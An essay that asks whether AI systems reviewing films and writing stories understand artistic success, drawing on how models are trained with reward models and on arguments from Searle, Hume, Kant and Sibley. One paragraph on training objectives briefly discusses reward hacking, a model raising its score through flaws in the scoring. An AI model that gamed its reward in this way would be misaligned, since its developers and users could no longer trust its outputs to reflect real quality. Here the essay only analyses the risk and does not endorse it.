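# Whether AI systems that produce films, stories and reviews understand success or only optimise a measure of it

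## What the question means and how the systems are made

AI systems write film reviews and short stories, generate video, and forecast how films will do at the box office. Some people think these systems have learned something about what makes a film or story succeed, while others think they only optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for success such as a star rating, without understanding what it represents. The dispute is as much about aesthetics and the philosophy of mind as about machine learning, and it arises partly because people use "success" and "understand" in several senses.

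A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and usually train further to give responses people want. A model that reviews films is a convenient test case. Suppose someone gives it a film's script and it returns eight hundred words of criticism and a verdict. What would it have to know to understand that the film worked?

Following a film's story does not show that a system understands whether the film succeeds. *CineSubBench* (2026), a test of film understanding based on subtitles, requires a plot premise, a synopsis, a key message of 8 to 25 words and up to four genre labels. A system could get all of these right without judging whether the film is good. Sounding like a critic does not show this understanding either. One model-written review in *ZYN* (2023) calls a film "absolutely terrible" and tells readers to save their money, but never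 names the film. A passage by another small model of that period, in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023), ends with "4/10. Recommended. 8/10". Current models rarely make such obvious mistakes, but that does not settle the question, because fluent praise can come from judging the film or from long exposure to how reviews sound.

### Five things "it worked" can mean

A film can succeed by earning money, pleasing its audience, winning over critics, having artistic value, or doing what its maker intended. Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982) did far better in some of these ways than in others.

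*Blade Runner* did not earn back its $28 million budget, according to the British Film Institute's essay *Blade Runner* (2015). Test audiences had disliked an early cut, and the film's backers responded by adding a voice-over and a happy ending, according to TCM, the American classic-film channel. The opening crowds were still lukewarm, but science-fiction fans gave the film their Hugo Award, so different audiences judged it differently. Critics were divided too. EBSCO's *Release of Blade Runner Heralds a Science-Fiction Classic* cites as typical Roger Ebert's verdict that the film was "a stunningly interesting visual achievement, but a failure as a story".

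The film later gained a following on home video, and when Scott's Final Cut came out in 2007, many critics reversed their first opinion. By then the film had been on the US National Film Registry for fourteen years. The registry selects films for their cultural, historical or aesthetic significance, according to the Library of Congress's *Librarian of Congress Names 25 More Films to National Film Registry* (1993). A place on the registry is good evidence of artistic value, but it is still an institution's judgement, which can change as the critics' did.

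The maker's own aim is hard to identify. SlashFilm's *Blade Runner's Ending Wasn't The Only Reason Harrison Ford Hated His Voiceovers* reports that Scott himself rethought the ending after the test screenings shook him. The usual account is that the backers overruled him in 1982 and he restored his film later. If SlashFilm's account is right, a bad score from preview audiences changed what the director was trying to make, at least for a while. The changes did not make the film a commercial success, though nobody can know how the original cut would have sold.

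An AI-generated review that described *Blade Runner* as a failure would be right about ticket sales in 1982 but would disagree with most critics by 2007. The review would also need to specify which version it covered, since the BFI counts seven edits.

Researchers who study such models have to choose a proxy for each kind of success. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, measured acclaim, revenue and popular reception separately for 200 films. They took acclaim from a ranking based on decades of critics' lists and ballots, revenue from worldwide box-office totals, and popular reception from user ratings on the film site IMDb. They also recorded the number of IMDb votes as a sign of visibility, meaning how much people talk about a film, which is easy to mistake for success. Forty of the films are on both the critics' list and the box-office list,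 80 are only on the critics' list, and 80 are only on the box-office list. Users rated the films that are only on the critics' list higher (a median of 7.81) than those only on the box-office list (6.98), although the box-office films drew about twelve times as many votes. Part of the rating gap may come from who votes, since people who seek out an obscure film are more likely to enjoy it.

The target is even vaguer for cultural work in general. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) argues that AI research has a shared language for debating intelligence but no comparable one for saying when a cultural product does people good. Benefit to society is a broader concern than any of the five senses above, but it raises the same difficulty, since developers train systems to produce cultural work before anyone has settled what counts as doing it well.

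### How developers make a reviewing model

Unlike ordinary software, which follows hand-written instructions, general-purpose AI systems learn from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes how developers build them in stages.

The first stage is pre-training. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Take a review that has complained about the pacing for three paragraphs and continues "the last act is a". The network might give "mess" a probability of 0.5 and "triumph" 0.05. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really followed, so "mess" would cost about 0.7 and "triumph" about 3.0. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its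 units, to make the penalty smaller. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The probability of a whole review *y*, given a prompt *x*, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A network predicts the next word of a review better if it tracks whether the reviewer is pleased. So although the training procedure is not specific to films, it favours an internal representation of the reviewer's attitude, meaning a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to that attitude. A network can have this representation without knowing whether the reviewer is right.

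The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a request for a review, it may well produce more requests. Developers therefore fine-tune it by collecting examples of requests with good responses and training the network further on them, again to predict the next token. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes fine-tuning as the step that turns a predictive text model into an assistant.

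Imitation of examples has a limit, because people find it easier to tell which of two reviews is better than to write an excellent one. The next stage uses those comparisons. People read pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. A common form gives each text a positive strength *s* and sets

P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

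so that a review of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. Training raises the strengths of the texts that people chose. Afterwards the reward model can score reviews that no person has read.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust the model. In the version that *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses for stories, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets a reward. The algorithm computes how far each reward is above or below the group's average, then makes the above-average responses more probable and the below-average ones less probable. If four reviews of one film score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so the last two become more probable and the first two less probable. The whole procedure, from human comparisons to adjusted model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

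Developers can also use a model instead of people to rate responses. TDWI (2026), a trade site, describes a variant in which a model compares pairs of responses against a list of written principles, and its ratings train the reward model. A language model that rates or compares texts in place of a human reader is called a model judge. Researchers also use model judges outside training, to grade stories and reviews that other models write.

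### What is right and wrong in "programmed metrics"

Critics often say that these systems follow programmed metrics, and some metrics in this field fit that description. When a model learns mathematics or coding, developers can reward it for answers that pass an automatic check. *LLM Review* (2026) includes rule-based formulas, written by a person, for measuring a story's novelty, alongside scores from a model judge.

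The story system from Li and colleagues is a more typical mixture, in which the designers set several numbers by hand. During training, the reward model received +1 when its verdict on a pair of stories matched the reference verdict and −1 when it did not. The designers multiplied this reward by 1.5 for high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence correct answers, and by 0.5 for high-confidence correct answers, so that training would focus on what the model had not yet learned. They also chose qualities for the model to discuss, including coherence, originality and emotional engagement.

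None of those numbers specifies what makes one story better than another. Instead, professional screenwriters judged more than 4,000 pairs of stories and recorded only which one was better. They gave no reasons, so the designers had no rule to program even if they had wanted one. The network had to find some pattern that reproduced the verdicts. Similarly, no line of code in a reviewing model would set how much a clumsy voice-over counts against a film.

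The reward model in this system writes out reasons before its verdict. Its reasoning derives from analyses written by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues had Gemini analyse each pair of stories in both orders, and kept about 1,400 cases in which both verdicts agreed with the screenwriters'. This filter checked only the verdicts, so an analysis that reached the right one for reasons no screenwriter would accept could still pass.

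Other designs lie between a formula and a learned criterion. In *ZYN*, a person writes a yes-or-no question about the text, and a language model's answer serves as the reward. The person chooses the wording of the standard, but the score depends on how the model interprets it. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes a reward model trained on human-written stories and signs of what real readers preferred, so its standard depends more on the data and less on anyone's wording.

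People choose the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers, but that objective does not describe what the network has learned. A student who works only for marks may come to understand the subject or may learn the examiner's habits, and the marking scheme alone does not show which. There is reason to worry that a model will learn the equivalent of the examiner's habits. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it, and a model can engage in reward hacking, raising its score through flaws in the scoring. To find out whether either has happened in a given system, one has to examine that system, because the existence of a score does not settle it.

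### A working test of understanding

Four abilities, taken together, give the word "understand" enough content to test.

The first is recognising success in new cases. *Blade Runner* is useless as a test of this because a model trained on decades of praise for it can repeat the consensus. A fair test needs a script or film that nobody has reviewed yet.

A model should also give the reasons that drive its judgement. If it marks the 1982 version down and gives the voice-over as the reason, an experimenter can delete the voice-over and ask again. If the verdict stays the same, but changes sharply when the experimenter replaces Scott's name with an unknown director's, then the judgement depended on the name rather than the voice-over.

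The third ability is knowing which changes would help or harm a work. A model with this ability could identify how the happy ending changes the film for different audiences. Preview audiences wanted something less bleak, while many later critics preferred the open ending. Restoring the director's cut would be a poor recommendation if the model made it for every film.

The last is the ability to judge a work correctly when the usual signs of quality are faked. If an experimenter adds a festival prize, a famous cinematographer and some admiring quotations to a script without substance, the system's assessment of the script should hardly change. Bad formatting should not greatly lower its assessment of a strong script either.

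A model can meet any one of these conditions by a shortcut. It can meet the first by remembering films' reputations and the second by repeating stock critical phrases, so the four should be considered together. Each can also be met to a greater or lesser degree. Human critics misjudge new films and are swayed by prestige, but one mistake doesn't show that a critic understands nothing about cinema. Some philosophers would add that a judge must feel something in response to the work or care about it, so they would not consider even a perfect record on all four enough.

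### Knowing what is good and aiming at it

All four abilities concern what a system knows, not what it aims at. A system could have the knowledge or the aim, either one without the other.

A hack screenwriter may know what would make a scene honest but write the sentimental version because it sells. A reviewing model can be in a similar position. *Distilled Self-Critique of LLMs with Synthetic Data* (2023) includes one sample review that describes *No Country for Old Men* as drab and far too slow and another that describes its pacing as perfectly balanced. The first was written in response to a request for a negative review, so it does not show whether the model could recognise a good film. Conversely, a director may sincerely want above all to make a great film but have no idea how. A model would resemble that director if its training rewarded the right thing but the model never learned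 to detect it.

A model's "aim" can mean whatever its outputs keep tending towards when circumstances change, whether or not the model wishes for it. This aim may depend on the request. Jee and Shaw ask models which of two films they prefer and, separately, which they would recommend to a general audience. A model could answer the two questions differently even if its knowledge of the films stayed the same.

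The word "optimise" is also ambiguous, because it could describe the training algorithm or the trained model. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise its score. The weights stay fixed after training, and a model writing a review is not necessarily calculating how to score well. Developers can also optimise at the time of use, as in *StoryAlign*, where a reward model picks the highest-scoring of several finished stories, but this step is separate from writing them.

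Developers recognise the difference between following a standard and understanding it. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that it hopes for "genuine understanding and, ideally, agreement" rather than mere adherence to its values, and acknowledges that its training methods are still imperfect and imprecise. The passage concerns conduct and values in general rather than art in particular, and it expresses only a hope. Lambert points out in lecture slides on training from human feedback that a constitution of this kind is an input to training and does not state how the finished model will behave.

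## The argument that a program only follows instructions

Many people who doubt that a model that reviews films understands them say that a computer only follows its program. People use that remark to make several different arguments, and the oldest is about who wrote the program.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The engine, she wrote, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Applied to a model that reviews films, her remark gives this argument:

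1. The machine does only what its program determines.
2. People wrote the program, so they already knew how to do whatever the machine does.
3. A machine that only carries out what people already knew how to do has no understanding of its own.
4. So a reviewing model has no understanding of its own of what makes a film succeed.

The first premise is true of a language model, except that the software often picks each token at random according to the network's probabilities. This is a small exception, because the random draw is not a plausible place to look for understanding.

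The second premise is harder to defend. Lovelace herself noted that people need not work out a formula before giving it to the engine, as long as they know the series of operations. In one example, three cards used repeatedly would replace 330 in solving a set of ten equations. So even on her account, the engine could produce results that nobody already knew.

In 1950 Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection, which he took to mean that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines can, especially when people do not immediately see what follows from the facts they have. This is a weak defence of machine understanding, since surprise depends on what the observer failed to foresee, and even a roulette wheel can surprise people.

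Turing's idea of a learning machine is a better answer. He proposed programming something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and educating it with rewards and punishments. The teacher would often not know what was going on inside it. Developers now make language models in roughly this way, and nobody writes the weights by hand. People therefore did not write most of the program, unless "program" means only the training code, which leaves out most of what determines the review a model produces.

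This defeats the version of the argument that Lovelace's remark suggests, but a defender can drop the premise about who wrote the program. A learned program is still a program, and perhaps running a program is never enough for understanding.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that a program only follows instructions. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people would say no, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could give the same answer by using stored information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle calls "strong AI" held that such a program literally understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories.

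Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the symbols he returns "answers", and the rules "the program". They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers like any other English speaker. In time the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's, although he still does not understand a word of Chinese.

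The argument runs as follows:

1. The man in the room does everything that a computer running the program does.
2. He understands no Chinese.
3. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.
4. So running the right program is not enough.

The argument also applies to learned programs. With enough time, a man could compute a language model's Chinese output by hand, multiplying and adding the numbers in its weights, without learning any Chinese. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine, and he allows that an artefact with the same causal powers could understand. But he denies that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program.

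The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only part of a larger system. That system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Some critics would say that a second subsystem in him now understands it. Searle replies that the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that the only reason to credit the second subsystem with understanding is that it produces the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

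Searle is right that the systems reply gives no reason to think that the system understands. But his answer assumes that if the man understands nothing, no process inside him does either. He needs to argue for that assumption, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. The man's lack of understanding is much weaker evidence about the process he has memorised than about the man himself.

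In the robot reply, which came from Yale, the computer sits inside a robot with a television camera and working limbs, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Searle first points out that this reply concedes that understanding depends on more than handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. This argument persuades only someone who thinks that Searle has to know about the connection. If a symbol gets its meaning from its causal links with the world, those links exist whether or not he knows about them.

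Another reply is that a program would understand Chinese if it simulated the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. This reply is relevant to language models because they are neural networks. Searle imagines a man who produces the same pattern of firings by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern but not the brain's power to produce understanding. He does not identify what gives the brain this power, which he regards as an empirical question.

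### A room that produces film reviews

Suppose the symbols coming into the room are the script of an unreleased Chinese film, and the symbols going out are a review. Readers in Beijing find the review perceptive, but the man does not know that there is a film. The premises about him have not changed, so anyone who accepted Searle's conclusion about the hamburger should accept it about the film.

However, a program's output is weaker evidence of understanding when it reviews films than when it answers Schank's questions. The question about the hamburger has a right answer, whereas critics disagree about films, so passing as a critic is easier than answering the questions correctly.

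The film case also shows that understanding a language is different from understanding success. Suppose the man were replaced by a fluent reader of Chinese who has no interest in cinema and uses a manual that turns features of a script into a verdict. He would follow the plot and understand every word of the review he copies out, but he might have no idea why the film succeeds. Teaching the original man Chinese would therefore remove the ignorance Searle describes, but it would not teach him why a film succeeds.

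A good enough rule book would also let the room pass the working test of understanding set out earlier. If an experimenter deleted a clumsy voice-over from the script, the man would hand back a suitably different review. People who agree with Searle and people who use "understand" for the abilities themselves would agree about what the room can do. Those who agree with Searle would still attribute even a perfect record on the test to a good program, while the others would say that the room understands films, whatever the man knows.

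Writers on film sometimes use Searle's terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" more loosely than he did. Szabó (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Film Criticism*, describes weak AI as a simulation that relies on knowledge from people, and strong AI as something that can solve a problem by understanding it. In this sense, a reviewing model might progress from weak to strong as it improved. For Searle, the terms are rival claims about what a program is, and the man in the room would understand no more if the reviews got better.

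### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

A related argument is about what a model learns from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Stevan Harnad recast Searle's worry in 1990 as the symbol-grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary finds each symbol explained only by other symbols. Harnad argued that symbols must at some point connect to something outside language, such as perception or dealings with other people.

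The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this line of thought to language models in 2020. Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. Meaning links words to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to convey.
2. A model that learns from text alone receives only the form of language, meaning the words and their arrangement.
3. Form alone is not enough to recover the link.
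4. So such a model cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

Some philosophers reject the first premise as too narrow. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a tradition in which grasping a concept consists mainly in mastering its connections to other concepts. On this view, nobody grasps "bachelor" without connecting it to "man" and "unmarried", and text contains plenty of evidence about such connections. This answers only part of the argument, because a reader could learn that critics connect "flat" with "lifeless" and "dull" and still be unable to recognise a flat performance.

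The second premise does not fit many current models, because developers train them on images, audio or video as well as text. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared in response to both pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and text about it in several languages. Searle could respond as he did to the robot reply, since pictures also reach the network as numbers. The premise still fits a model that has learned about films only from scripts and reviews.

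The best evidence against the third premise comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. Researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves. When the researchers withheld every game with a particular opening from training, about a quarter of all possible games, it still produced legal moves in those games.

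The researchers then examined the network with probes, which are small separate models that learn to read a property off a network's activity. The probes recovered whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. This showed that the information was present, but not that the model used it. So the researchers changed the activity that stood for one disc, flipping it from black to white, and the model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. It was therefore using its internal board to choose moves. The model had formed this representation from text about the game, without being shown the board.

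Othello is a simple case, with 64 squares, three possible states for each and no hidden information, and Beckmann and Queloz warn against extrapolating from it to the wider world. Bender and Koller's defenders can add that the model has learned the structure of the game without learning that its symbols refer to discs on a board. That seems a fair reply about reference, but making it means giving up the claim that training on text teaches only which words tend to follow which.

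Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Dimitri Mollo and Raphaël Millière that offers an answer about reference too. Training keeps the internal states that help the network do its task, much as natural selection keeps a heart because it pumps blood. A state with this history has a function, so it can be wrong, as when it becomes active for the wrong thing. Even if this is right, training may have given the internal representation of a reviewer's attitude described earlier the function of tracking that attitude and not the film's quality.

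The argument from text also matters more for some kinds of success than for others. Critics' acclaim consists largely of words, in reviews, ballots and lists, so a model trained on text has direct access to most of it. The model has less direct access to audiences' enjoyment, because most people who enjoy a film never write about it.

### From the training objective to what the model learned

The remaining argument is the one people usually have in mind when they say that a model "only optimises a metric":

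1. Training adjusted the model to raise a score.
2. A model learns only what its training rewards.
3. So the model has learned to raise the score and nothing else.

The second premise is ambiguous. It is roughly true that a model learns only what helps raise its score, but many things might help. Training a network to predict moves in a board game rewards it for keeping track of the board, though this is not part of the objective. Similarly, a network trained only to predict the text of reviews developed the "sentiment neuron", a unit that tracks whether a review is favourable.

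A training objective also leaves open how the network achieves it. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed this by training a small network on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112 like the hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network soon memorised the training examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

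By then it had learned a general method. It treated each number *a* as an angle θₐ on a circle and combined the angles with standard formulas from trigonometry, such as

cos(θₐ + θᵦ) = cos θₐ cos θᵦ − sin θₐ sin θᵦ

A full turn of the circle brings the angle back to the start, so wrapping needs no extra step. On a single circle, neighbouring answers get almost the same score, so the network combined circles of five frequencies, and only the right answer scored highly on all of them.

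The objective was the same throughout, so someone who knew only the objective and the network's perfect score on its training examples could not have told whether it was memorising or calculating. The objective still mattered, because the general method appeared only when it included a penalty on large weights, which favours simpler solutions. A network that has learned a deeper method does not always use it. Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board, possibly because simpler rules of thumb are enough when few moves remain.

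A more modest version of the argument survives. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, a network will never learn a distinction that never helps it predict the output. If the good films in the training text were always the ones that reviewers called good, training would not teach the network to tell the two apart. The two do sometimes differ in the text, since critics change their minds and explain why, as many did about *Blade Runner*. Whether there are enough such cases to teach the difference is an empirical question.

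People often make the same point by comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, yet people love films that do nothing to help them reproduce, and nobody concludes that a critic understands only reproduction. This works as a counterexample to the general rule that a process which optimises for one thing can produce only that thing.

The comparison with evolution is less useful as a guide to language models. Evolution produced people who then learned their tastes over a lifetime of watching, talking and being moved, while training adjusts a model's weights directly on records of other people's tastes. The training signal is also much closer to the behaviour in question. A reward model can score every review, which natural selection never did, so a flaw in the score can shape the reviews directly. The comparison also starts from the fact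 that people understand films, while it is still in doubt whether the models do.

### Kinds and degrees of understanding

Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, but he puts the programmed computer's understanding at zero, along with that of his car and his adding machine. More recent work tries to specify what would put a system above zero. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarises one framework, in which a machine that performs well on tests may understand on an ability-based account but not on an account that also requires a good internal model of the subject.

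Beckmann and Queloz connect degrees of understanding to what researchers find inside networks. They begin with conceptual understanding, in which one internal pattern activates for the many ways a thing can appear. In a reviewing model, this might be a pattern that activates for an intrusive voice-over, whether the text is a complaint about "narration" or a transcript of the voice-over itself. The pattern must also affect what the model does. When researchers raised the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude to ten times its normal maximum, the model responded that it was the bridge.

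State-of-the-world understanding adds facts and keeps them up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its board. For a film, that could mean tracking which characters know a secret by the third act. Principled understanding, the most demanding kind, requires a compact procedure that covers many cases. Beckmann and Queloz's clearest example is the circle method for addition, where everyone agrees on the principle. Whether artistic success has such principles is a question for the theory of taste.

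Researchers have also found that a model tends to use good and bad mechanisms at once. To add 36 and 59, a version of Claude combines an estimate of about 92 with the final digit, which separate mechanisms work out. In logic problems, mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements sound can outweigh one that correctly follows the form of the argument. A reviewing model might likewise contain a sound assessment of a script's structure that has little effect on the verdict because the director's name influences it more.

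Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that such internal representations can be real and useful, and asks how much they prove. He imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so they give the same answer to every possible question about the map. Both then receive reports about all fifteen possible connections in a different environment, but only one can use them to build a new map. No test on the old map would have revealed this difference.

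The same could be true of a model that has absorbed critics' standards. It might apply them well to films that nobody has reviewed, but still be unable to work out a new standard from examples when a new kind of film appears. Describing the new standard to the model would not test this, because Wu treats learning from a description and learning from examples as separate abilities. His argument shows that good judgement under existing standards does not establish that a model could discover others. It does not show that any actual model lacks either way of learning.

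*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives a practical reason to keep asking whether AI systems understand. In its example, a doctor has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. She cannot tell from a score of 95% on a medical test whether the model relied on shortcuts. She also cannot simply check its record on similar cases, because she needs knowledge of the disease to know which cases are similar. A producer with an unusual script has the same problem, since the model's record on past films helps only if the producer knows which of them resemble the script in the ways that matter.

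Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who tries to do without the word "understanding" will reintroduce the idea under another name. On their account, a model understands to the extent that it has sound mechanisms that operate reliably in the right cases and control its output. The doctor's problem shows that people need to tell good mechanisms from bad ones, but it is less clear that "understanding" is the right name for the good ones. Searle could accept the distinction and say that it separates reliable programs from unreliable ones, with no understanding in either.

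### What argument alone can settle

The fact that a system runs a program, or that training raised its score, does not show that it has learned nothing about films. A perceptive review also does not show that the model understood the film.

Searle argues that running a program is never sufficient for understanding. If he is right, this is as true of the best reviewing model as of one that gives every film four out of ten. His argument therefore cannot be used to compare models, for example to tell which of two responds to the script and which to the director's name, and no test of their reviews could refute it.

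## Whether artistic success can be put into a rule, and whether judging it takes feeling

The network that learned to add on a circle found one compact method that works for every sum. A model could learn artistic success in the same way only if such a method existed for art. A film's revenue is a number regardless of how anyone feels about the film, but philosophers have long disagreed about whether artistic value follows rules and whether someone who feels nothing can judge it.

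### Hume and the joint verdict

David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) begins with two common opinions that conflict. One is that a feeling cannot be mistaken, because it refers to nothing beyond itself, so everyone's taste is equally good. The other is that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton.

Hume treated the rules of art as general observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages, so experience can correct them. He thought the Italian poet Ariosto pleased readers through his clear and forceful expression, despite his incoherent stories. But if readers turned out to enjoy the incoherence itself, it would not be a fault, and the rule against it would be wrong.

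Some readers' pleasure is better evidence of artistic success than others'. Hume illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One calls it good except for a slight taste of leather, and the other notices a taste of iron. People laugh at both until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather strap is found at the bottom. Hume says the two men had delicacy of taste, the ability to notice every ingredient in a mixture. He thinks a good critic also needs good sense, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics with all five qualities.

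A common objection is that Hume's account is circular, because people can identify good critics only if they already know which works are good. Hume answers that whether someone has the five qualities of a good critic is a question of fact, even if it is hard to settle. The key in the wine barrel supports him, since it showed that the men had tasted something real, and nobody had to agree first about how good the wine was. An experimenter could run a similar test with a film script by planting a small flaw, such as a character who knows something too early, and seeing which readers notice.

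A reward model trained on human preferences resembles a record of such a verdict. Li and colleagues came fairly close to Hume's standard by using professional screenwriters, who at least have practice. An average IMDb rating is further from it because anyone can vote. But Hume also wanted critics to return to a work several times, since showy beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. He trusted admiration that lasts for centuries most of all, and no panel can provide that for a film that opens next month. If critics in 2007 were right about *Blade Runner*, a reward model trained on the judgments of a panel of critics in 1982 would have misjudged it.

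Combining the votes causes another problem. Hume accepts that some differences of taste are nobody's fault, and suggests that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Suppose half of a panel strongly prefers story A and the other half strongly prefers story B. The usual formula for a reward model then gives the two stories equal strength, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

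A single score cannot distinguish a story that divides good judges from one that leaves them indifferent, because it would be the same if every judge had tossed a coin. Developers could reduce this problem by training separate scores for different kinds of reader.

### Kant and the judge's own pleasure

No panel would have satisfied Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790). He thought that a person who calls something beautiful is relying on his own pleasure in it, yet also claims that everyone else ought to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* names these two conditions subjectivity and universality. The pleasure comes from a free interplay of imagination and understanding, with no concept that fixes what the object ought to be like. Part of his argument can be put in three steps:

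1. To judge that something is beautiful, a person must feel pleasure in it.
2. Neither a rule nor a report of other people's pleasure can force him to feel it.
3. So neither can replace his own judgement.

Kant compares judging beauty to tasting food. Even if a diner likes every ingredient the cook lists, he still has to taste the dish to know whether he likes it. Similarly, a hundred people who praise a poem may make a reader doubt whether he has read enough poetry, but they cannot make him find it beautiful. Other people's agreement carries more weight on questions of fact. If a man thinks he sees a forest in the distance and everyone else sees a town, he has good reason to think he is wrong.

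In Kant's view, someone who judges a thing beautiful claims that everyone should agree. That claim cannot rest on what he calls "a collection of votes", because votes show only that people do agree. This limits any score that a network learns from preferences. If the whole public had poor taste, a perfect predictor of its preferences would reproduce that poor taste. Kant also distinguishes "this rose is beautiful" from "roses in general are beautiful", a conclusion reached by comparing many separate judgements. He counts only the first as a judgement of taste, and a model's score looks more like the second.

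Kant also suggests that people form an idea of the normal human figure by laying a thousand remembered figures over one another, and notes that adding up the measurements and dividing by a thousand would give the same result. The average figure breaks no rule, but it has nothing characteristic about it. Many people worry that writing by AI systems will have the same flaw, and that it will be kitsch, which imitates the outward features of art and relies on stock emotions. But a network that learns from many works need not produce their average, so Kant's example suggests a flaw to look for without showing that AI writing has it.

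When used against a reviewing model, this argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that someone has to feel the pleasure to the claim that the judge has to feel it. Even if Kant is right that beauty is nothing without reference to feeling, a system that felt nothing could still be right about which films would give well-prepared viewers that pleasure, just as a deaf engineer could be right about which halls have good acoustics. The system would not be making a judgement of taste in Kant's sense, but its predictions might be enough for a producer choosing between two scripts. Kant himself accepts wide agreement across times and peoples as evidence of taste, though he considers it weak.

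### Sibley on "graceful" and "delicate"

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Frank Sibley (1959) argues that no list of ordinary features, however long, guarantees that an aesthetic term such as "graceful", "balanced", "moving" or "sentimental" applies to a work. He calls a term aesthetic if people need taste or perceptiveness to apply it. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a painting is mostly pale blue and green, but not everyone will see that it is serene. The serenity still depends on ordinary features like the colours, and a good critic can often point to the ones responsible.

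No combination of features like pale colours and slender lines guarantees that a vase is delicate. These features usually go with delicacy, but they also go with insipidity, so a vase could have all of them and be insipid. Similarly, regular metre gives one poem strength and makes another monotonous, and long takes and sparse dialogue can make one film scene serene and another lifeless. Other concepts work differently. Any figure with four equal sides and four right angles is a square. Nobody can give a complete list of what counts as intelligence, but enough abilities together put it beyond doubt that someone is intelligent, and skill at chess never counts against it.

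Sibley allows some exceptions. Ordinary features can rule a term out, since a painting entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish. A rule can also work within a narrow range, as when thinner glass is more delicate. He is discussing particular qualities, not whether a work is good overall. He would also deny that qualities like balance are criteria of a good work, but he treats that as a separate question and does not argue the point. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a later article, supports his main thesis by noting that critics often use aesthetic terms to define one another.

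If Sibley is right, a written formula for artistic success will fail. A program that gave points for long takes and sparse dialogue would score a lifeless scene as highly as a serene one with the same features. It is less clear that a neural network must fail, because Sibley says people learn aesthetic terms from examples rather than rules, and a network also learns from examples.

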